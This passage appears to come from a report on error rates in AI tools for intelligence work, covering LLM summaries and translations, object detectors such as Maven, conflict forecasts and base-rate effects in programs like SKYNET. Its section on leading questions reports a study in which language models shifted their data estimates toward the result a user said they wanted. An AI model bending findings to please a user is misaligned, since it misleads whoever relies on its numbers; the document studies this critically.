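Part of the gap probably comes from the methods. Du and colleagues used a rule-based program to mark the phrases. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged 82% of the marked pairs correct. About a third of the pairs were plain negations, so the figures do not measure lost hedges alone. Belem and colleagues had not fully validated their method for whole documents. Both studies provide much stronger evidence that the errors lean towards certainty than they do for any particular error rate.

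Du's summaries also left out 45 to 50% of the marked findings. Summaries are supposed to leave things out, so this is not an error rate. When instructed to stick to the source and preserve uncertainty, the models omitted only 32 to 41%, and the share of retained findings stated as definite fell to between 24 and 29%. The analyst's wording of the request therefore partly determines what a model omits.

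Models can also overstate how widely a finding applies, for example by reporting low morale in one battalion as low morale across the army. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

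### Translation and transcription

Translation errors are most serious in languages with little training text. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) examined language models' translations into English from several such languages. The models often hallucinated when translating Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad. Some output was unrelated to the source sentence, some matched its topic but not its meaning, and some translated it but added invented content. In many cases, the models hallucinated every sentence in their translations of a set of medical conversations. Gemini's translations from Nigerian Fulfulde scored about 21 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers considered that score too low for the translations to be usable.

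Some of the invented translations were aggressive or violent. In an intercepted message, such a sentence could look like a threat and replace the real content, producing both a false positive and a false negative.

Dialects cause similar problems on a smaller scale. *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025) tested five models on translation between standard Bengali and Sylheti, which is spoken in north-eastern Bangladesh and nearby parts of India. Human raters examined 200 sentences in each direction and typically found hallucinated or inconsistent content in 15 to 17% of them. Adding guidance about the dialect to the prompt lowered the rate to between 12.6 and 13.8%. If errors occurred independently in 15% of sentences, a ten-sentence message would have only about a 20% chance of being translated without any.

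Both studies measured the translation of written sentences. Intercepted speech also needs transcription, which adds errors. If the software transcribes an officer's "fifteen" as "fifty", the translation model receives "fifty" as ordinary text, with no sign that the audio was unclear. A linguist who compares the translation with the transcript will find that they agree, and would have to check the recording to find the mistake.

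Summarising a transcript can then remove signs of doubt. People on the phone hedge more often with "I guess" or "or something" than with "it is possible that". *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that condensing transcripts of Japanese health videos tended to remove conversational hedges and keep more of the formal ones. The size of the effect depended on how the researchers prepared the input.

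### Changes over time

Analysts also track counts over time, such as the daily number of vehicles at a base or calls on a military network. A model describing these counts can miss a sudden rise (a false negative) or report random variation as a build-up (a false positive). *Testing Time* (2025), a paper from the University of Virginia's National Security Data and Policy Institute, tested how well 13 models describe such data. Models that received only text did worst, and models that could also process images did best, though still imperfectly.

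*BEDTime* (Sen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2025) tests 17 models on three tasks: judging whether a description fits a time series, picking the right description out of four, and writing one. On the first task, where guessing would score 50%, GPT-5.4-mini, the best model, judged descriptions of share prices correctly 68% of the time when it received the numbers as text and 79% when it received a graph. For the heart rates of newborn babies, it scored 63% and 69%.

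Human raters found that GPT-4o's written descriptions correctly identified the patterns in a data series in 89% of cases when the model was given a graph, but in only 36% when it was given the numbers. The descriptions placed the patterns at the right point in the series in 75% of cases from a graph and 23% from the numbers. GPT-4o is an old model, but the gap suggests that if an analyst pastes a column of daily counts into a chatbot, it may report a rise in the wrong week.

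The benchmark does not support all of the conclusions that NSPDI draws from it. The institute presents the work as a test of whether models can reconstruct events and identify causes. But Sen and colleagues removed the timestamps and used share prices, heart rates and artificial curves, so the benchmark tests whether a model can describe the shape of a line, not whether it can put six conflicting reports about a convoy in order. The institute also warns that models' judgements often become less reliable when models have more time to reason, but in the benchmark, asking text-only models to reason step by step raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average.

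Newer models can write and run their own code to analyse a time series, which should help with arithmetic. The best such system tested in *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) still got about 22 to 34% of questions wrong. The systems could choose suitable statistical tests but often missed important nuances.

### Leading questions

Analysts may include the answer they expect in a request, as in "show that the brigade is preparing to attack". In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) tested whether such wording changes a model's conclusion when the evidence stays the same. "Intelligence" in their title means the ability to reach correct conclusions, and "integrity" means sticking to them regardless of what the user hopes to hear.

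Researchers generated artificial price data for 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. Because they had created the data, they knew that prices rose in three of six departments and that the average increase across all six was 4.17% by the end. Simpler but defensible methods would give an average of about 2% over the whole period. Fourteen models analysed the data with code under three prompts. The neutral prompt asked them to determine the effect, while the other two began by stating what the user wanted, such as "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices post merger." With repeated runs and a second version of the data, relabelled as retail sales, this gave 2,160 responses.

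Allen and Peterson measured the shift as the share of the neutral estimate that disappeared under the prompt asking for no increase:

shift = (neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) / neutral estimate

A model that estimated 2% under the neutral prompt and 0.5% under pressure would have a shift of 1.5/2, or 75%. The estimates of the leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, fell sharply towards zero. The prompt asking for an increase generally raised the better models' estimates. The models that were most accurate under the neutral prompt often shifted most.

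Allen and Peterson suggest that a more capable model can find more defensible ways to analyse the same data and is better at inferring what the user wants. Alternatively, weaker models may have given such erratic estimates under the neutral prompt that they had no stable conclusion to shift. Fourteen models from four companies are too few to settle this.

Allen and Peterson argue that the instruction "use the attached dataset to show this" may change how a model presents its estimate but should not change the estimate. A sceptic could object that the instruction is an order to argue one side and that a helpful assistant should follow it, but Allen and Peterson's position is fair for anyone who relies on the number. Their experiment tested an explicit request for a particular result, not a milder leading question such as "Is the brigade preparing to attack?", and it used tables of prices rather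 than conflicting reports. For intelligence work, it supports only a limited warning that asking a model to show that an attack is coming risks a false positive, and asking it to show that troop movements are routine risks a false negative.

### From open material to classified reports

None of these experiments used classified reports. Hagar and colleagues used journalism and court documents, the studies of certainty used scientific and medical texts, and Allen and Peterson used invented prices. Summarising a secret report involves the same steps as summarising a public one, so the same kinds of error should occur, though their rates may differ.

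Classified material could raise error rates because reports contain cover names and unit jargon that rarely appear in public training texts, intercepts are fragmentary, and an adversary may have planted false information. But intelligence reports also usually describe particular observations and express uncertainty in conventional terms, which could lower error rates. In these respects they resemble radiology reports more than scientific papers, and Belem and colleagues found in their tests that models preserved the certainty of radiology text better. They suggest, but have not shown, that models have fewer familiar phrases to reuse when a text concerns one particular patient.

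Research closer to intelligence work has not filled the gap. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of work on public sources, found that most papers treat a drafted report as verified intelligence, and that none measured whether decisions became more accurate, faster or better calibrated. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing describe how to verify that a model's summaries are objective and traceable to their sources, as Directive 203 requires, as an open research question.

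## Why predictive models give wrong scores with high confidence

An object detector, unlike a chatbot, gives every answer a numerical score. Because of how the detector computes this score, it can differ greatly from the probability that the answer is correct. Most people will nonetheless read a score of 0.92 for "missile launcher" as a 92% chance that the vehicle is a launcher.

### From pixels to a score

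The detector receives a photograph as a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each colour at each pixel. The first layers of the network combine neighbouring pixels into simple features such as edges and corners. Later layers combine those into larger patterns, such as a long tube above a row of wheels. The network learns these features from labelled images that developers supply. Training adjusts the network until its features separate the labelled classes.

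The detector then picks out regions that may contain an object and computes a raw score for each class in each region. Raw scores can be any number, positive or negative. Many models turn them into percentages with a formula called softmax:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₖ))

Here zᵢ is the raw score for class i, k is the number of classes, and e is about 2.718. The exponentials are always positive, and dividing each by their total makes the results sum to one. The class with the largest result becomes the label.

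Suppose a detector has three classes and the photograph shows a combine harvester, which belongs to none of them. The harvester's long unloading pipe, folded along its side, resembles a missile tube.

| Class | Raw score z | e^z | Softmax result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 4.0 | 54.60 | 92.6% |
| Tank | 1.0 | 2.72 | 4.6% |
| Truck | 0.5 | 1.65 | 2.8% |
| **Total** | | 58.97 | 100% |

The 92.6% is the launcher's share in a comparison of three classes. The table has no row for "something else", so the three shares add up to 100%.

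Softmax also discards information about how well the object fits any class. Adding the same number to every raw score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels out. A real launcher with raw scores of 9, 6 and 5.5 would also get 92.6%, and so would an object that fits all three classes badly, with scores of −1, −4 and −4.5.

Some detectors therefore have an extra class for background, and others score each class separately, so the scores need not sum to one. Neither design fully solves the problem. With the usual formula for separate scoring, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the harvester's raw score of z = 4 would still become a launcher score of 98%. Only training can lower that raw score, and the training images may not have included harvesters.

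In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental program that was much less accurate than its confidence suggested. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right about 25% of the time but "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". Simpson blamed the training data. He did not give the number of images or explain how the program computed its confidence, so his account shows that a gap of about 65 percentage points can occur, but not how common such gaps are.

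### When the images change

The change of sensor and angle is a distribution shift, the same kind of mismatch with training data that also causes errors in language models. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes it as one reason models perform worse after deployment. A detector applies the same learned features everywhere. If every launcher in its training images stood on pale sand, those features may depend partly on the sand. On snow, the detector may then give a real launcher a low score (a false negative) and an unfamiliar rock or shadow a high one (a false positive).

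*Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, describes early Maven algorithms that labelled clouds as flying school buses. In Afghanistan in 2018, the software identified trees as people and rocks as buildings. The models' success rate later fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, snow and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets caused trouble.

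A model's accuracy can also vary widely between videos of the same war. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested a general model that matches pictures to descriptions on 289 images of vehicles, taken from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. The model classified the vehicles by function, such as truck or self-propelled artillery. Its accuracy was 81% and 88% in two of the videos but only 45% in the third, which the paper attributes to video quality. Someone who had tested the model only on the two easier videos would have expected more than 80% on the third. The study did not aim to build the best possible classifier, and a model trained on such vehicles might do better.

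The type of scene can matter as much as image quality. Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, trained three widely used detectors on three collections of overhead photographs. They then generated 5,453 artificial images in which they could vary the scene, season and weather. Across detectors and collections, performance was repeatedly weak on urban and industrial scenes, and results on the artificial images predicted weaknesses on real ones.

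The team also added about 2,000 real photographs of a weak type of scene to the training data. This raised the detectors' average precision by up to 13%, counting a detection as correct only if the overlap between its box and the true box was at least half of their combined area. Average precision summarises how precise a detector is as its threshold is lowered to find more of the real objects. Crowded backgrounds may also make detection harder. A lack of examples probably doesn't fully explain the weak scenes, because one of the collections already had a surplus of sunny urban photographs.

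Larger or more general models do not reliably solve the problem. *SULAND v2* (2026) tested models that detect landmines in photographs from drones and ground robots. The models ranked differently on images from unfamiliar conditions, and larger versions did not consistently keep more of their accuracy than smaller ones. A buyer who compares products only on familiar images could therefore choose one that performs worse than its competitors in unfamiliar conditions.

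*Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested models that search for whatever object the user names. Their cumulative F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, fell sharply when the test reached the last two of four image collections. These two contain objects of very different sizes and, in one case, 37 similar types of vehicle, ship and building. Because the cumulative score still included the easier images from the start of the test, the score on the harder images alone must have been even lower.

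Developers can repair some of this damage if somebody notices it. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps saw an algorithm get worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Soldiers on a training range can see that the software has missed a target because they know where the targets are. They often lack that knowledge over enemy territory, and the detector's scores may stay high while its accuracy falls.

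### Maven's published accuracy

The most often repeated accuracy figures for Maven are 60% for the software and 84% for human analysts. In March 2026, Air Force Times, citing a 2024 Bloomberg report, described them as the Defense Department's own data on identifying objects and added that Maven's accuracy drops below 30% in adverse conditions.

*Inside Project Maven, the US Military's Mysterious AI Project* (2024), a Bloomberg podcast based on Manson's reporting, made a narrower comparison, about tanks. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, while Maven was closer to 60%. Unnamed experts told Manson that Maven's rate could fall "as low as" 30% with snow or cloud in the image, or when it searched for a new type of object. The later article referred to objects instead of tanks and presented the experts' estimate as Pentagon data. It also left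 out the drop for new types of object, which may be the more serious problem because a user can see snow in a picture more easily than a gap in the training data.

Even the original figures are hard to interpret. The podcast does not specify how many images were used, or whether the soldiers and the software had the same images and time limit. The phrase "correctly identify a tank" suggests a detection rate, in which case the software missed about 40% of the tanks. That rate would not show how many other things the software labelled as tanks.

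Older figures vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a claim that Maven identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy one week into its first combat trials in 2017. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong during its early use by special operators in Somalia. The two figures could both be true, because Kraus's describes precision and the 80% has no stated denominator. The Economist's review adds that long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed. Calculating precision from this figure would also require the number of correct detections.

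All of these figures are old, and developers have changed the algorithms many times. Bloomberg counted more than 50 rounds of improvement to the platform in the first ten months of its use for Ukraine. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, and its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims "high accuracy". *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*, from MeriTalk, reports that the agency has also accredited two imagery models against formal criteria, one of them from Maven. Accreditation is better evidence than a claim of "high accuracy", but neither gives a commander an error rate. CSIS's detailed 2026 account, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, reports large gains in targeting speed but no recognition rate. The 60% figure may well be out of date, but assuming any particular improvement would be a mistake.

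### Wrong labels, few examples and old records

A model can also give wrong scores in familiar conditions if its training labels do not record what its users want to know. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, distinguishes a measurement procedure from what it is meant to measure. The difference is easy to overlook when both have the same name in a spreadsheet.

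Suppose an intelligence service wants to find members of an armed group from phone records. It has no membership list, so developers label 100 people as members because analysts once suspected them, partly because they often changed phones. Only 80 of them belong to the group. A model that reproduced these labels perfectly would score 100% when tested against them, but a fifth of the people it flagged would not be members. It would also have learned what suspects have in common, so a journalist who often changes phones could get a high score, while a careful member who hardly uses one could get a low score. More records labelled the same way would not correct either error, and the test would not reveal them.

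Rare targets cause a different problem, a shortage of training images. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* points out that pictures of pedestrians are much easier to collect than pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles. According to the Economist's review, training a single Maven algorithm might take 10,000 labelled images. The public collection that Alblas and colleagues used has about 50 for each of its 18 types of military vehicle. With so few examples, a model learns only some of the ways a real launcher can look, so it tends to produce false negatives. It can also produce false positives if most of the examples share an irrelevant detail, such as a parade ground.

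A shortage of real cases makes testing unreliable too. If a detector finds 40 of 50 launchers, its measured detection rate is 80%, but its true rate could plausibly be from about 67% to 89%. Developers can add artificial images to the training data, but these show only variants that somebody thought to create.

A system can give a wrong result even when its image model is right, if the records it uses are wrong. A detector may correctly find a building, and the software may then match its coordinates to a database entry labelled "barracks". If the building has since become a clinic, the result is a false positive. The system can also produce a false negative when the army has moved its barracks to a site with no entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* links ageing target databases to the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026.

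Old records could matter more as the software takes on new tasks. In Defense One (2025), NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described plans for Maven to detect anomalies, such as a truck in an unexpected place or a suddenly busy weapons facility. An anomaly is a departure from a stored record of what is normal. If that record is a year old, a new bus route may trigger an alert, and a military build-up that began before the last update may already count as normal.

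### Decoys and camouflage

Unlike weather, an adversary can choose the image changes that most mislead a detector. Decoys tend to produce false positives because their makers copy the features that identify a real target. This resemblance raises the score, so a high score offers little protection against a good decoy. Camouflage tends to produce false negatives by hiding or breaking up the same features. An army that displays decoys and conceals its real launchers can cause both errors at once, and the false alarms may draw analysts' attention away from the missed launchers.

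Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, told the same Air Force Times reporter that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. He considered it effective against uncamouflaged targets in large offensives. His estimate comes from drones at the front, not satellites, and he did not describe a controlled test. The estimate still fits the warning in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) that a target-recognition system may excel in clear weather but fail in fog or against camouflage, and that users struggle to predict when it will fail.

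### Forecasts of conflict and attack

A forecasting model scores events that have not happened yet, for example by estimating the probability of violence or the number of deaths in a given area and month. The Violence Early Warning System (ViEWS), for instance, uses records of past events to predict the risk of conflict across Africa (*Mapping the long-term trajectories of political violence in Africa*, 2026). Military staff have also tried to forecast individual attacks. *Raven Sentry*, published by the US Army War College, describes a system that intelligence staff in Afghanistan built with commercial experts in 2019 and 2020. It reports that the system helped predict attacks, but that the end of the war cut the project short.

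These models can score well without predicting any new conflict. Suppose a country has 1,000 districts, of which 50 saw violence last month. This month the violence continues in 45 of them, stops in 5, and breaks out in 5 districts that were quiet. A forecast that repeats last month's map is right for 990 districts, or 99%. It finds 45 of the 50 violent districts, a detection rate of 90%, and its precision is also 90%. But it misses all five outbreaks, where warning is most needed.

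Researchers therefore compare their models with a "no-change" forecast of this kind. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) did so for HydraNet, a neural network, over 36 months of data held back from training. For violence involving a state, the results were:

| Measure | No change | HydraNet | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.943 | higher |
| Average precision | 0.28 | 0.447 | higher |
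| Brier score | 0.01 | 0.012 | lower |

AUC, the same measure as AUROC, shows here how well a forecast ranks violent cases above peaceful ones. HydraNet had a much higher AUC and average precision than the no-change forecast, so it was far better at ranking places by risk. An average precision of 0.447 still implies many false alarms.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if violence occurs and 0 otherwise. HydraNet's score was no better than the benchmark's and may have been slightly worse, but the benchmark's score is rounded too coarsely to tell. The no-change forecast is hard to beat because most places stay peaceful. In the example with 1,000 districts, it would also have a Brier score of 0.01, despite missing every outbreak. HydraNet's scores combine outbreaks with continuing violence, so they do not show how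 many outbreaks it predicted.

The model in *The geometry of conflict* (2026) illustrates the problem. It looks for recurring patterns in past deaths and makes forecasts only for zones that recorded deaths in the previous 12 months. These zones contain most future deaths, so the restriction reduces overall accuracy only slightly. The model can predict that fighting will spread to a quiet spot within an active zone, but not that it will break out anywhere else.

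The researchers add that any general model trained to minimise error is unlikely to predict outbreaks. In the example, a quiet district has a 5 in 950 chance of violence, or about 0.5%. Even if the model found a district with ten times that risk, a forecast of violence there would be wrong about 19 times out of 20. The researchers suggest scoring models separately on active and quiet zones, and highly rewarding correct predictions of an outbreak. Another option is to forecast a range of outcomes with a probability for each, as *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) does. The most likely number of deaths in a quiet district is zero, but this kind of forecast can also show a small chance of many deaths.

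Rapid changes in conflict cause both false negatives and false positives. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) converted forecasts into yes-or-no predictions and mapped the errors. False negatives increased as conflict spread in Mali and along the border between Sudan and South Sudan. False positives increased in north-eastern Nigeria as violence declined, because the model's risk estimate for the area stayed high.

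Violence later returned to north-eastern Nigeria, and the paper argues that the underlying risk had never gone away. Some of the false positives may therefore have been sound warnings about places where violence happened not to break out. Labelling a truck as a launcher is plainly an error, but one month without violence does not make a forecast of a 30% risk wrong. An evaluator has to check the calibration of many such forecasts.

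## Rare targets, thresholds and the number of false alarms

A model that ranks cases well can still raise far more false alarms than true ones if its target is rare. In the example of 200 vehicles, one in ten was a launcher, and 64% of the flagged vehicles were launchers. An intelligence service that searches a country's phone records for members of an armed group may have to find one person in ten thousand. At that base rate, even a model with better detection and false-positive rates than the launcher detector will be wrong about almost everyone it flags.

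### From the base rate to precision

Suppose a service screens 1,000,000 people, 100 of whom are real targets. Its model flags 90% of the targets and 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Harmless** | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| **Total** | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged people are targets, so precision is about 0.9%. The list contains 111 harmless people for each target because the harmless group is so large that 1% of it far exceeds 90% of the targets.

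Bayes' rule gives the same result for any numbers. Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Out of N people, the model correctly flags N × b × d and wrongly flags N × (1 − b) × f. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels out:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

With a false-positive rate of 0.01% instead of 1%, the model would wrongly flag about 100 people and still find 90 targets, so precision would rise to 90/190, or about 47%. Finding all 100 targets at the original false-positive rate would help much less, giving a precision of only 1.0%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson similarly concluded that the false-alarm rate limits the usefulness of software that detects break-ins to computer systems, and that the rate such software needs may be too low to attain.

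The rule is easier to apply repeatedly when it uses odds, the probability that a person is a target divided by the probability that he is not:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × d/f

Before the flag, the odds of a target are 1 to 9,999. The flag multiplies them by 0.9/0.01, or 90, which gives 90 to 9,999 and again a precision of 0.9%. A flag that multiplies the odds by 90 is strong evidence, but the starting odds are so low that most flags are still false alarms.

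### Moving the threshold

A service can lower the false-positive rate of an existing model by raising its threshold, but the model then misses more targets. The table shows the results of four thresholds for one model, assuming that the scores of targets and harmless people follow two bell curves of the same width.

| Threshold | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Targets missed | False alarms | Precision |
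|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 99% | 1 | 99,990 | 0.1% |
| Medium | 1% | 90% | 10 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| High | 0.1% | 70% | 30 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| Very high | 0.01% | 46% | 54 | 100 | 32% |

At the very high threshold, the false-positive rate is 0.01%, but the model finds only 46 of the 100 targets. To find 90 of them at that rate, the service would need a model whose scores separate targets from non-targets more clearly.

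A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical one. Each threshold gives one point. Random guessing produces a diagonal line, while a good model's curve rises steeply towards the top left corner. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the same measure that researchers used for hedged answers and conflict forecasts.

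The model in the table has a nearly perfect AUROC of about 0.995, but the area under the curve covers all thresholds, and a search for rare targets can use only the far left of the curve, where false-positive rates are tiny. *Cost Curves*, a 2006 paper on comparing models, uses a quotation to make a similar objection. It argues that a measure that averages over all possibilities is worthless for choosing between two models if their curves cross and the user knows on which side of the crossing the right threshold lies.

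### What each error costs

The ROC curve shows which combinations of errors are available, but the best one depends on what the errors cost. Suppose that a person has probability p of being a target. Let C_FP be the cost of acting against a harmless person, and C_FN the cost of leaving a target alone. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_FP, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

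p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the general theory of decisions in which different errors carry different penalties.

Some responses take few resources, such as sending a drone to look. If missing a target is 200 times as bad as wasting a flight, the service should send the drone whenever the probability of a target exceeds 1/201, or about 0.5%. Flights near that threshold are worth making even though about 199 of every 200 find nothing. Lecture slides by SLDS-LMU, a data science group in Munich, make the general point that it can be better to choose the less probable class.

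A strike cannot be undone, so suppose that the harm of killing a harmless person is 3,800 units, while the harm of missing a target is still 200. The service should then strike only if p exceeds 3,800/4,000, or 95%. The two rules give very different lists when each is applied to the bell-curve model.

| Response | Act above | Targets found | Targets missed | Harmless people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
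| Drone flight | 0.5% | 76 | 24 | about 1,940 |
| Strike | 95% | 6 | 94 | about 0.1 |

If the service ordered strikes at the threshold for sending a drone, it would hit about 25 harmless people for every target. If it sent drones only at the threshold for strikes, it would never take a closer look at 94 of the 100 targets. Anyone whose probability of being a target is between 0.5% and 95% should get a closer look but not be attacked.

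The rule requires a calibrated probability for the individual, not the precision of the whole list, which averages over strong and weak cases. In the bell-curve model, precision at the medium threshold is 0.9%, but a person who barely passes that threshold has a probability of about 0.07%. The strike rule also requires a false-positive rate of about one in nine million, which nobody could verify without testing the model on tens of millions of people known to be harmless.

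The figures of 200 and 3,800 are invented, and choosing real ones is a moral and legal judgement. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* compares three legal positions, none of which sets a percentage. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The edition of the US Law of War Manual that the article quotes rejected any such legal presumption and left commanders to decide in good faith on the information they had. The International Committee of the Red Cross called for a careful assessment of whether there are "sufficient indications to warrant an attack".

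### SKYNET

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to find rare targets in this way with a program called SKYNET. The Intercept (2015) published presentations about it that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. The more detailed one, NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), describes how agency staff searched for couriers who worked for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The staff scored about 55 million "selectors", identifiers such as phone numbers, that had appeared in Pakistan but never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. They computed 80 features from each phone's records, including how many mobile phone cells it had visited and how many calls it received, but did not use the content of calls.

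The staff had only seven known courier phones. Their first detector averaged the profiles of these phones and looked for others close to that average. When they set the threshold so that it found half of the couriers, it also flagged 20% or 43% of the other phones, depending on the features used. They then tried a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. They held out each courier phone in turn, trained the model on the other six and on ordinary Pakistani phones, and tested whether it could find the one they had held out. This model still missed half of the couriers, but the false-positive rate fell to 0.18%.

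To get more training examples, the staff collected phone numbers from intelligence reports containing the word "courier" and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. This reduced the false-positive rate to 0.008%.

Even these low false-positive rates produce many false alarms. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that 0.18% of 55 million is about 99,000 phones. It does not mention the lower rate, which would give 4,400. Nobody outside the agency can calculate the model's precision, because the number of couriers is unknown. If 100 of the phones belonged to couriers, the model would find 50 of them, and its precision would be about 0.05% at the higher rate and 1.1% at the lower one.

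The rates are uncertain. With seven test cases, "half" means three or four. If the model found four of the seven, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 90%. The lower false-alarm rate would correspond to only eight false alarms in a test of 100,000 phones. The seven cases were also pairs of phone number and SIM identity, not necessarily seven people. If one courier used two of them, the model could learn his habits from one phone and recognise him on the other, which would make the test too easy.

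Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticised the program after the technology website Ars Technica examined the slides in 2016. He said that there were too few known terrorists to train and test a model, and that the results would be worthless if the agency had used the same records for both. The second criticism does not apply to the courier phones, because the staff left each one out of training when testing on it. It may apply to the ordinary phones, because the slides do not show whether the agency used the same 100,000 for training and testing. If it did, the measured false-positive rate would be too low. Ball was milder in comments to SC Magazine, where he called random forests a good method but considered the training data insufficient and unrepresentative, and the validation inadequate.

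The agency had another reason to think that the model worked. Among the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already "tasked", or selected for surveillance by the agency. A random selection of 500 would have contained 0.64 on average. This is good evidence that the model ranked suspicious phones above ordinary ones, but weak evidence that it found couriers. The Intercept reported that the part of the list visible in the slides also included Taliban suspects, members of Pakistan's own intelligence service and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". Some of the 21 may also have been among the extra training examples, which would help explain their high scores.

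The slides name one person whom the model flagged, Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. His phone was probably the highest-scoring of those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. A slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and noted that he worked for Al Jazeera. Zaidan, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden, "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) pointed to the report's finding that the agency's information seemed to reflect a journalist's normal contact with sources.

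If Zaidan's denial is true, he is a predictable kind of false positive, because a reporter who covers militants may travel and make calls much as their couriers do. But he already had a number in a terrorist watch-list database, so the government seems to have suspected him earlier, and the accusation probably did not come from the model. The slides contain no evidence for the label.

How the agency used the scores is even less clear. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) warned that the program might have mislabelled thousands of innocent people, but a wrong label does not show that the person was attacked. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but he was not referring to SKYNET in particular. Just Security thought it unlikely that the program selected targets by itself, and more likely that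 its output was one source among several. A second NSA presentation published by The Intercept supports this reading. It lists the courier models alongside other signals, such as frequent changes of SIM card, and includes a "human in the loop" to evaluate the results.

Zaidan later sued, claiming that the United States had put him on its "Kill List", an informal name for its list of people approved for killing or capture. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* (2018), the court dismissed his claim, finding it too speculative to infer that he was on the list from his presence in an intelligence database. His co-plaintiff, the American journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem, had survived five attacks in Syria, and the court let his case continue. Klehm's *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing* (2021)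 reports that an appeals court later dismissed Kareem's case too. Neither ruling established how the agency used SKYNET's scores.

### When a second test helps

A second test can greatly increase precision if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. Suppose the service in the example of 1,000,000 people checks all 10,089 people on its list against a different kind of evidence, again with 90% detection and a 1% false-positive rate. This test flags 81 of the 90 targets and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless people, so precision rises from 0.9% to 45%. The second flag multiplies the odds that a person is a target by 90, as the first did. However, the second test also misses nine of the targets that the first one found, which lowers the overall detection rate from 90% to 81%.

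For the two tests to be independent, a harmless person wrongly flagged by the first must be no more likely than any other harmless person to be wrongly flagged by the second. Being caught by the first test must also not affect a target's chance of being caught by the second.

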